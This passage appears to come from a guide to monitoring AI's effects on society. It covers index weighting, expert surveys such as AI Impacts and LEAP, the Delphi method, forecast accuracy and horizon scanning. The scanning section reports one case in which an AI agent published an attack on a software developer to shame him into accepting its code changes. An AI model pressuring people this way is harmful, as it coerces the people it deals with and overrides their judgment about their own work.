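Country B wins under equal weights, and Country A wins if the first pillar counts for half and the others for a quarter each. They tie when the first pillar counts for about 43%. Data can't show whether 40% or 45% is correct, because the weight is someone's judgment of how much the pillar matters.

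The Global Index's weights go back to an exercise in which the project's core team divided 100 points between the pillars of the first edition. Civil society gets only 10% in the new edition, partly because its data are harder to compare between countries. That is a sensible reason to trust the pillar less, but the low weight also means that citizens' real influence over AI policy adds little to a country's score.

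Adeleke and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by recalculating the ranking with other weights and methods. Norway stayed first throughout the range they publish. China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. The real uncertainty is larger, because these ranges leave out each country's highest and lowest rank, as well as the methods that changed the ranking most, such as geometric averages, which reward balanced scores.

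A single score has advantages. A minister who would not read 38 indicators may notice that their country has fallen 20 places. Random errors in separate indicators partly cancel out when they are combined, and publishing the weights lets critics test them. Readers can safely use the Global Index to tell countries near the top from those near the bottom, which may be enough for a donor deciding where to look first.

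For most other decisions, the separate figures are more useful. The index's average of 35 does not show a government what to change, whereas Adams and colleagues' finding that only 18% of countries require disclosure of the government's own AI systems identifies a specific gap. They wrote most of their report in such counts because they found them clearer and easier to act on than scores. A single score also gives governments a reason to choose whichever improvements are easiest. A ministry that wants to climb the ranking can publish several voluntary guidelines in the time it takes to set up one regulator.

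## Running and reading expert surveys

Laws and incident records show only how institutions have responded to AI so far, so a monitoring team needs surveys to learn what experts expect next. Experts' answers can change even when AI has not, and hundreds of experts can be wrong in the same direction, so surveys are a weak basis for predicting when AI will reach a milestone. They are much better for tracking how expert opinion changes and where experts disagree.

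### Whom to ask

The choice of respondents can change a survey's result tenfold. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people arriving at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be representative of other groups.

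The researchers' figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 the project invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. It offered $50, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of about 15%.

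The other 85% didn't answer, and worried researchers may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, which is good evidence against this bias. Other biases remain. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, and they expected human-level AI sooner. A survey team can correct for such differences by giving under-represented groups more weight, but only if it recorded them.

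### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts also asked about the automation of human work in two ways. One version concerned machines that outperform humans at every task, and the other concerned the full automation of every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 results, the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance at these dates:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
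|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Every occupation automatable | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The date forecast for every job should therefore be no later than the date forecast for every task, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so differences between the groups answering each version can't easily explain the gap. Perhaps people think of something small when they read "task" and of surgeons and teachers when they read "occupation".

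A government shouldn't plan around either date, but both moved earlier, and that shift is more believable than the dates themselves because AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical from year to year. Some of the shift may still come from a change in the sample, since the 2022 survey invited authors from two venues and the 2023 survey from six. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious reason for respondents to have really changed their minds. Comparing only authors from the original two venues would help separate the two effects. The date for every task had barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2061 for the first and, in a preliminary analysis, 2059 for the second.

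The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports a survey from 2024, so its answers are about two years old. It describes advanced AI as coming sooner than researchers had thought.

Polls of the public have the same problem with wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with a different question. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Someone who compared the lowest of these figures from spring with the highest from autumn could wrongly report a 22-point swing in public opinion.

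### Ratings, probabilities and how to combine them

Asking people whether they agree with a statement is quick, but those who agree can interpret the statement differently. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* shows this in a panel of economists, who vote on a statement, rate their confidence and can add a comment. John Vickers of Oxford agreed, but noted that he took "increase" to mean compared with a world without AI. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin voted "uncertain" because he thought the effect was probably positive but couldn't tell whether it was substantial. His vote alone wouldn't show that he was unsure about the size of the effect rather than its direction.

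Survey respondents can give numerical forecasts that someone can later check, such as a growth rate for 2030 with a range around it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of this kind for economics. Probabilities can also help with yes-or-no outcomes. In *Methodology of the RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll*, Kapteyn, Meijer and Weerman (2014) asked Americans for the percent chance that they would vote for each candidate. This format improves forecasts made several months before an election.

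Very small probabilities are harder to collect. AI Impacts describes an earlier experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave the chance of human extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts says that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That argument seems right for a median of 5%, but a survey about much rarer events should test both formats.

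The analyst then has to combine the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves. Both steps require judgement, and the choice of merging method can make a large difference. For example, if five experts put the chance of some event by 2035 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90% (invented numbers), the median is 10% but the mean is about 31%.

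| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 10% |
| Average of the odds (geometric mean), turned back into a probability | 20% |
| Ordinary average | 31% |

Experts disagree, so no single figure represents their view. For the extinction question in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Researchers should state their method before the data arrive, and report the median with the range covering the middle half of the answers.

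### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of group discussion without its social pressure. An organiser runs it like this:

1. Recruit perhaps 15 to 30 people with different knowledge, and define every term in the questions.
2. Have each person answer alone and give reasons.
3. Send everyone the median, the middle half of the answers and the reasons, without names. Include the reasons of the people furthest from the median.
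4. Let each person revise the answer or explain why they are keeping it.
5. Repeat until the answers stop moving, which usually takes two or three rounds, and report any split that remains.

Suppose a ministry asks five people what share of its contract reviews AI will do by the end of 2027, and they answer 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The person who said 60% explains that a neighbouring ministry already uses such a tool for half its contracts. In the next round the answers are 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 60%. The median has risen from 15% to 35% because one person shared information the others didn't have.

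Suppose the organiser had sent back only the median. The person who said 60% might have been embarrassed to be 45 points from it and dropped to 25%. The answers would have been closer together, but the group's forecast would have been worse. Discussion helps when participants have different information and can explain their answers. It produces conformity when participants can see who is senior, when one person speaks first, or when they learn what others think without learning why.

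Conformity is costly because the benefit of asking many people depends on their making different mistakes. If each person's error has a typical size *s*, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* people is:

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If 30 people make unrelated errors, their average is off by about 0.18*s*, where *s* is the typical error of one person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 0.72*s*, about the same as for two people whose errors are unrelated, and recruiting another 300 people would barely help. The organiser should therefore keep the first-round answers, which people gave before they could influence each other. Showing half the group only the numbers and the other half the reasons as well would also help show whether the numbers or the reasons change people's answers.

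### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts survey draws a new sample each time, whereas a *panel survey* questions the same people each time, so it can show who changed their mind. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run every month for three years.

*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel with 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were very accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute weights to match the US population. Each survey wave covers one or two themes and mixes forecasts for the next year or two with much longer-term ones. Panellists explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation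 in the first three waves. The launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), prints the questions in an appendix, as any survey should.

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panellists spread their probability over levels of a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these mean expected levels for AI in 2040, among people who answered both times:

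| | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover 264 people, of whom 74% ended within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Opinion therefore moved up modestly.

The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" as the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, which sounds like a bigger change than 0.20 points. But a small shift in an expert's probabilities can change which level is most likely. Someone who gave 41% to level 7 and 39% to level 8, then swapped the two figures, would add to the increase in that share, although their expected level would have risen by only 0.02.

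### Why matched respondents matter

If each wave's average includes everyone who responded, the experts' average could have risen without anyone changing their mind. In this illustration, economists rate AI's impact lower than technologists do, so the average rises when 20 economists stop answering.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 50 people, average 7.0 | 30 people, average 7.0 |
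| Technologists | 50 people, average 8.5 | 50 people, average 8.5 |
| Everyone | 7.75 | 7.94 |

The overall average rises by 0.19, almost exactly the change LEAP found among its experts. Among the 80 people who answered both times, however, the average is 7.94 in each wave.

Matching respondents across waves also removes much of the random noise, the advantage that Kapteyn and colleagues describe for their election poll. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each wave has 200 respondents. With two separate random samples, the average would typically shift by 0.12 through chance, so a rise of 0.20 would be weak evidence of a real change. If the same 200 people answer twice and their two ratings correlate at 0.7, the typical chance shift is only 0.07.

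The people who stay may differ from those who leave, though. The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters in the launch panel. Regular forecasting may also change people, for instance by making them follow AI news more closely than their colleagues. Recruiting some new members each year and comparing their first answers with the veterans' would show whether this is happening.

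### Reading what the question asked

In its launch report, the Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. When the Institute posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that this scenario best matched reality, not how likely the scenario was.

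A predicted vote share isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that exactly 23% of colleagues will pick the rapid scenario may think it has no chance of being the most popular choice. The Institute corrected both the report and the post, but an automatic summary below the post still presents 23% as a probability.

Wave 8's headline date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is easy to misread in a similar way. It applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition of AGI is also unclear, because the main text requires AI to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals at most non-physical work, while a footnote mentions top human performance.

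In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June, many questions came with a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which fits the last two rows, but the increase in the first row is more than twelvefold. Without either condition, experts put the risk at 2% by 2050, so people can quote 1%, 2% or 5% from the same panel. The gap between the columns also can't be attributed to faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and panellists may have allowed for that.

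Panellists' written reasons are often more useful for monitoring than their median forecasts. Optimists and pessimists in Wave 9 agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one. A monitoring team can watch for this by recording what governments do after each serious incident. Wave 9 panellists also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, so the forecast is only a narrow guide to how soon governments will intervene.

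Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, asked about the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance that growth will be at least 10%. Hardly any group expects people to become much more satisfied with their lives.

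### How accurate the experts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated recent progress in AI capabilities. In Wave 8, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

The experts could have made a better forecast by extrapolating the existing trend. They predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which implies a doubling time of about 216 days. That is longer than even METR's long-run figure of 196 days, which is for the 50% horizon. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which would give about 5.8 hours. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he forecast 6 hours as a member of the panel, and in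 October he judged that this seemed on track. METR moved to new tasks in November, so the final figure may depend on which task set counts. But much stronger models have come out since May, and 3.4 hours will almost certainly prove too low.

The same thing happened on other questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Only 23% of LEAP experts expected saturation by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
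| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd's 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 in AI Impacts' 2024 survey | September 2026 |

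An earlier contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked experts and superforecasters about long-term dangers and near-term events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scored the near-term answers. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, where assuming that little will change often works well. The same assumption produces large errors when the quantity being forecast doubles several times in two years.

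Some of the apparent underestimation comes from when forecasts are scored. A forecast for December 2026 can be shown to be too low in July, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Scoring in October therefore mostly catches forecasts that were too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. They misjudged AI's capabilities much more than its economic effects.

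### Incentives and herding

People who work for AI companies know about unreleased models, but they benefit if others expect great things from AI. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so leaving them out could hardly change the median. LEAP also compared the answers of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists across its questions. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a significant difference, against about 20 expected by chance alone.

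That result may hide a real division between academics and staff at the leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common each view is. But LEAP's industry group is mostly people from outside the leading companies, so the survey couldn't easily have detected this difference.

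People with a stake in the answer can still be right. Todd found that company leaders were a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, but that their predictions would have been fairly accurate if dated up to a year later. Superforecasters, who had less to gain, did worst. A survey should include company staff and report their answers separately.

Herding is harder to detect. LEAP's results are public, so panellists could read the first wave's answers before answering the same question again. Between the two waves, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17. Superforecasters may have learned from the same surprising year as everyone else, or they may have moved towards the experts because they saw the experts' answers. Surveying new recruits who haven't read the reports would help distinguish between these explanations.

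AI models are a cheaper source of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates from several leading models, updated in near real time. The best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. But the models learned from much of the same text as experts, including what experts have published, so their agreement with LEAP is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups.

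### A small panel for one ministry

A ministry can't recruit 400 people, but it could run a useful panel with thirty:

1. Invite people by name from at least four kinds of employer, including AI companies and firms that merely use AI. Describe the topic in neutral terms.
2. Ask eight questions every six months. Keep five identical every time, and make at least two of them resolve before the next round.
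3. Put one question in two wordings and assign them at random. With thirty people only a huge difference will show, so pool the results over several rounds.
4. Before reading the answers, write down what a simple continuation of the trend would give. If the panel can't beat that figure after three or four rounds, use the trend for the number and the panel for its reasons.
5. Collect each answer privately, with a sentence on what would change the person's mind.
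6. Report the change only for people who answered both rounds, with a count of how many moved up, down or not at all.

A result might then read: "Of 26 members who answered both times, 11 now expect AI to handle more of our casework by 2028 than they did in May, 4 expect less and 11 haven't changed. Most of those who changed their answer cited the same supplier's product." The last sentence lets readers see that the 11 who now expect more may all have reacted to one piece of news.

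## Scanning for early signs of change

Expert surveys and indicators cover only what someone thought to ask about or measure. In October 2026, the owner of a website for volunteers who rebuild the code of old video games stopped accepting new projects, saying that the way people used AI had broken the community. No benchmark, payroll record or adoption survey would have shown this, because nobody had set out to measure what AI does to hobbies. To find such changes, a monitoring team needs *horizon scanning*, an organised search for early signs of change, followed by sorting and interpretation.

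A *weak signal* is an early, ambiguous piece of evidence that something may be changing. The management scholar Igor Ansoff brought the idea into business planning in his 1975 article "Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals". He argued that a company that waits for clear evidence may have too little time left to respond, so it should take cheap, reversible steps while the evidence is vague and commit more as it gets clearer.

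Most candidate signals turn out not to matter. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes a weak signal from noise, which is a random fluctuation or a fault in detection, and from a "blip", which is real but temporary and unimportant. Suppose a court receives three times as many AI lawsuits as usual in one month. The increase could be chance, one law firm clearing its backlog, or the start of a lasting rise, and the team can't tell which until it sees the filings from later months. Since a team will be wrong about most items, it should not spend long on each one.

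### The procedure

Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute that does horizon scanning for clients, divides the work into scoping, scanning and sensemaking, which it carries out in eight steps.

1. *Set the scope.* The team writes down one question with clear limits. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics* gives the example of how rising seas will affect chemical emissions from coastal landfills. "The future of AI" is too broad, while "What could change how people here learn skilled work by 2030?" would do.
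2. *Choose varied sources.* Besides news and research papers, the team might read court filings, job adverts, hobby forums and foreign newspapers. Fraunhofer ISI deliberately includes sources that specialists in the field don't normally use.
3. *Log each item in a fixed form.* The form separates what happened from what it might mean, and records who reported it first.
4. *Remove duplicates.* Ten articles about one announcement are one item.
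5. *Group the items.* Events that look unrelated may have a common cause.
6. *Score them.* People score separately before they discuss anything, as in the Delphi method.
7. *Interpret them in a workshop.* For each important item, the group lists rival explanations and what each would lead it to expect next.
8. *Hand over.* A named person receives the result and has to answer by a set date, even if the answer is "we'll do nothing, because...".

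### How scanning teams work

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives. It found that practice varies widely and that teams struggle to interpret early signals, and it calls for robust standards. Part of its evidence comes from Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which gathered 64 openly available technology scans from the same years, so the two reviews aren't independent.

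The technologies the OECD singles out include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. A scan for new technologies will look at patents and laboratories, which would not reveal social effects such as the closure of a volunteer website. A team interested in how AI affects society needs different sources.

Scanning can be as simple as a weekly meeting. In *Honing Our Edge*, Tse (2026) defines a signal as information about a recent event, often small or local, that gives clues to a potentially significant future. This year, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government unit, began spending an hour every Monday discussing odd recent events with the whole team, including interns. In one of these events, an AI agent published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to a project.

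The Centre separates collecting items from interpreting them. Staff can pick up an item from a blog, a video or a conversation without having to justify it first, then work out what it might mean at the Monday meeting. At one meeting, everyone brought one "weird" item and tried to explain why it was weird. They concluded that weirdness is entirely relative, which is a good reason to have several people discuss each item, since someone who finds it ordinary may know something the others don't.

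The team also groups related items. For example, it grouped attacks on food delivery robots in America with fitness trainers in China who visit customers at home, since both may reflect a change in the services people want delivered. These groups become research projects, teaching examples or alerts to other teams. These uses suit a unit whose job is to make the rest of government think ahead, but a ministry that needs its scanning to lead to decisions should require a formal reply.

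EU institutions scan on a slower, stricter schedule. Scanners post what they find on a shared platform, and participants in monthly workshops look for connections. According to the European Commission, some of these workshops lead to a further session, where participants choose the three signals out of about 20 that could be most important.

### A scan of military AI

In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked what issues will arise as armed forces use AI to enhance human performance. They recruited 33 people from eight countries to propose issues that were new, plausible, important and specific. Research on artificial general intelligence was too broad, for example, but decisions about targets made jointly by people and AI would qualify. Merging duplicates left 62 issues.

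Each participant then gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000, which forced them to choose between issues they might otherwise have rated equally. Hereth and colleagues converted the scores to *z-scores*, which measure how far a score lies from that person's average in units of their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out their scores are. Suppose two people's scores both average 500, but the first person's have a standard deviation of 200 and the second's have one of 30. A 900 from the first and a 560 from the second both become +2, so people who use the whole scale don't have more influence than those who score more cautiously.

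Twenty of the participants discussed the highest-scoring issues at a workshop in Boston in June 2022. (The paper gives the shortlist as 20 issues in one place and 12 in another.) Each issue had at least two "cynics", who had not proposed it and who researched it beforehand. Everyone then scored the issues again, anonymously and without any pressure to agree.

The final list has 12 issues, which the group sorted by when they would matter most:

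| Period | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 3 | AI that helps commanders decide; training for people who work with AI |
| 5 to 10 years | 5 | AI in recruitment; AI in war games; protecting civilians |
| Over 10 years | 4 | Hacking of brain implants; linked brains and individual responsibility |

The method is careful, but the workshop took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the paper came out in December 2025, about three and a half years into the first five-year period. Some participants pointed out that armed forces were already using AI in recruitment, so at least one item was hardly an early sign. A group that scans a fast-moving field should publish its list within weeks and write the paper afterwards.

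The choice of participants probably affected the result too. Twenty-six of the 33 came from the humanities and social sciences, and half of the final issues concern technology that acts on the brain. Some focus on the brain was inevitable because the subject was human enhancement, but a group with more logistics officers might well have chosen different issues.

### From 1,200 items to a matrix

The United Nations Environment Programme and the International Science Council ran a much larger scan of threats and opportunities for the planet and human wellbeing, with AI as one topic among many. An analysis of the results appeared in 2026.

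| Stage | Who took part | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Open survey, May to July 2023 | 790 people in 132 countries, from 6,000 invitations | About 1,200 early signs |
| Sorting | Three teams of analysts, then 42 experts in workshops | 29 groups and 280 candidate signals |
| Rating | 512 of the original 790 | Scores for likelihood, impact and timing |
| Selection | An expert panel | 20 signals |
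| Influence mapping, September 2024 | 24 panel members | A 20-by-20 matrix |

The panel filled the matrix by asking how growth in each signal would affect each of the others. The answers ran from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). Signals weren't scored for their effect on themselves, so the matrix holds 380 judgements.

The analysts then added indirect effects by multiplying the matrix by itself. If A promotes B with a score of 2 and B promotes C with a score of 3, A gets 2 × 3 = 6 for its indirect effect on C, before rescaling. This captures chains that a simple list would miss, but it also compounds mistakes. If the panel gave A's effect on B a 2 when it should have been a 1, the indirect effect comes out as 6 instead of 3.

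Signals with large totals are *hubs*. The biggest hub was political decisions becoming disconnected from scientific evidence, which the panel thought would strongly promote eight other signals. AI's effect on human agency was among the signals that others influence most.

The analysts tested the hubs by randomly resampling the data 10,000 times (a bootstrap). This kind of test can show that a hub's lead is larger than random variation in the scores would produce, but not that the scores are right, because every run uses the same 24 people's opinions. Those people also discussed their scores, which then moved closer together, so they count for fewer than 24 independent judgements. The test also doesn't cover the 260 candidates that never entered the matrix. The panel may be right that ignoring science is the most influential problem on the list, but one would also expect that answer from a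 panel chosen by a science council.

Several of the 20 "weak signals" were already well known, including resistance to antibiotics, which the World Health Organization had ranked among the top ten threats to health, and fossil fuel subsidies, which the analysts themselves rated low for novelty. This is partly because a signal normally had to rank in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood to make the shortlist, and people tend to think an event is likely when they have heard of it before. An exception let in any "wild card" that at least five respondents flagged. A team looking for surprises should reserve several places on its list for wild cards, whatever their likelihood.

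### One signal, worked through

Users of decomp.dev, the website for rebuilding games, practise *matching decompilation*, which means writing source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. A program can check whether the code matches, and the site showed each project's progress as a percentage. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported the owner's announcement on the day it appeared. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* gives a narrower account of what closed, so the log should describe the event and not the headline.

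| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The owner closed the public index and stopped accepting new projects |
| What did not happen | Existing project pages stay online, and the site still tracks them |
| Date of event; date logged | 15 October 2026; 20 October 2026 |
| Best source | The owner's statement on the site |
| Owner's explanation | People use AI to "finish" others' projects and rush out poor versions, without contributing to the originals |
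| If it spread | Fewer people might learn difficult skills by working on shared projects |
| Next review | April 2027 |

Someone could have logged an earlier sign of change. The software developer Willison had noted that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, massively sped up one hobbyist's work on a 1990s snowboarding game. The evidence was a progress chart on decomp.dev.

The next step is to list competing interpretations. The obvious one is "AI killed a hobby", but VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that the site's owner doesn't think AI itself is the main problem and says it can greatly speed up the work when people use it properly.

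| Reading | Evidence for it | What one would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work so well that collaborating loses its point | A game used to take a team years | More finished work from fewer people, where a program can check answers |
| Cheap contributions overwhelm those who maintain projects | Copies of projects by people who put in little effort | More submissions, with a smaller share worth accepting |
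| Public scores encouraged the wrong behaviour | The owner says progress became a "hollow numbers game" | Trouble mainly on sites with rankings |
| One volunteer had had enough | The owner runs the site alone and didn't want to police hundreds of projects | Similar closures in fields where AI is little use |

These readings can all be partly true, and similar cases help show how much weight each deserves. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an amateur used GPT-6 Astra to solve a code from 1809 in six hours, and that some code-breakers regret how easily puzzles that had gone unsolved for centuries can now be solved. Their hobby became less satisfying without anyone copying their work or flooding them with rubbish, which supports the first reading.

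Jazzband, a group that shared the upkeep of open-source software, is evidence for the second. It let every member change the code directly. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Jannis Leidel said a flood of AI-generated contributions had made this unsafe, since only one in ten met projects' standards. Leidel added that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had stopped paying for bug reports after fewer than 5% proved genuine. AI did poor work in those cases and impressive work on the ciphers, and it seems to have done both at decomp.dev.

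To find more cases, a team needs some idea of where AI will succeed next. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) suggests looking for fields where experts have already listed the open problems, the material is digital, and someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Identifying places in old photographs and some family history might qualify. The team should search just as hard for volunteer groups that AI has helped. Even decomp.dev's owner says the new attention brought in some sincere contributors.

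Five people might then score the signal from 1 to 5. These scores are invented.

| Question | Scores | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to spread to other volunteer groups within two years? | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| How much would it matter? | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 3 |
| How poorly do existing indicators cover it? | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The workshop should spend its time on the second row. Those who answered 1 or 2 may have been thinking of games, and those who answered 5 of the volunteer-maintained software that banks and hospitals run on. If so, they don't disagree about the signal and should score the two kinds of project separately.

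Finally, the team turns the signal into an indicator. It could draw a random sample of volunteer projects that were active at the end of 2025, including some in fields where AI is little help, and record three things every six months:

- whether the project has closed or restricted new contributors
- how many people had work accepted
- what share of submissions the project accepted

If the first reading is right, the number of people should fall but output should not. If the second is right, the share of submissions that are accepted should fall. If projects where AI is little help close as often as other projects, the cause is probably something other than AI.

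Some volunteer projects have always closed, so the sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in the rate. Suppose 3% normally close or restrict access in six months. In a sample of 200, a doubling would mean 12 projects instead of 6, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000, it would mean 60 instead of 30, which would be hard to explain by chance.

### How scans fail

Collecting items is easy and fun, so teams collect too much. Suppose a team logs 1,500 items a year and 30 of them matter. If it flags 80% of those 30 and 10% of the rest, it passes on 24 useful items and 147 useless ones. Only one flagged item in seven deserves attention, and recipients will soon stop reading them. The team would do better to pass on three items a month and explain why each one matters.

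Favourite topics are harder to notice because everyone on the team shares them. *Trouble on the horizon* argues that asking stakeholders for hot topics or priorities isn't horizon scanning in itself, since it mostly catalogues ideas people already have. To counter this, a team could require that a third of the items come from sources that none of its members read for their job. It could also use cynics, as the military scan did. Counting items by topic every quarter would also show whether the team keeps finding the same thing.

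Often nobody acts on the results of scanning. Government scanning units in Britain and Australasia have struggled because their work didn't fit the timetable of decisions and they couldn't show that anyone had used it. *Scanning the horizon*, a review of about 100 articles on methods, also lists poor communication and vague criteria for setting priorities among the challenges.

*Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* (2012) describes an exercise in which twelve conservation organisations each assessed the same 15 issues from an earlier scan to work out how they should respond. An organisation monitoring AI could ask a school inspectorate, a labour ministry and a regulator to assess its issues in the same way. An issue that all three dismiss can go back to the log, but if each assumes another is handling it, someone needs to be made responsible for it.

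### Checking old scans

*Looking back from the horizon*, by the consultancy Firetail, says that people can practise foresight for years without learning whether they are any good at it, because they get no feedback. Few teams check whether they were right, and those that do mostly look at their successes.

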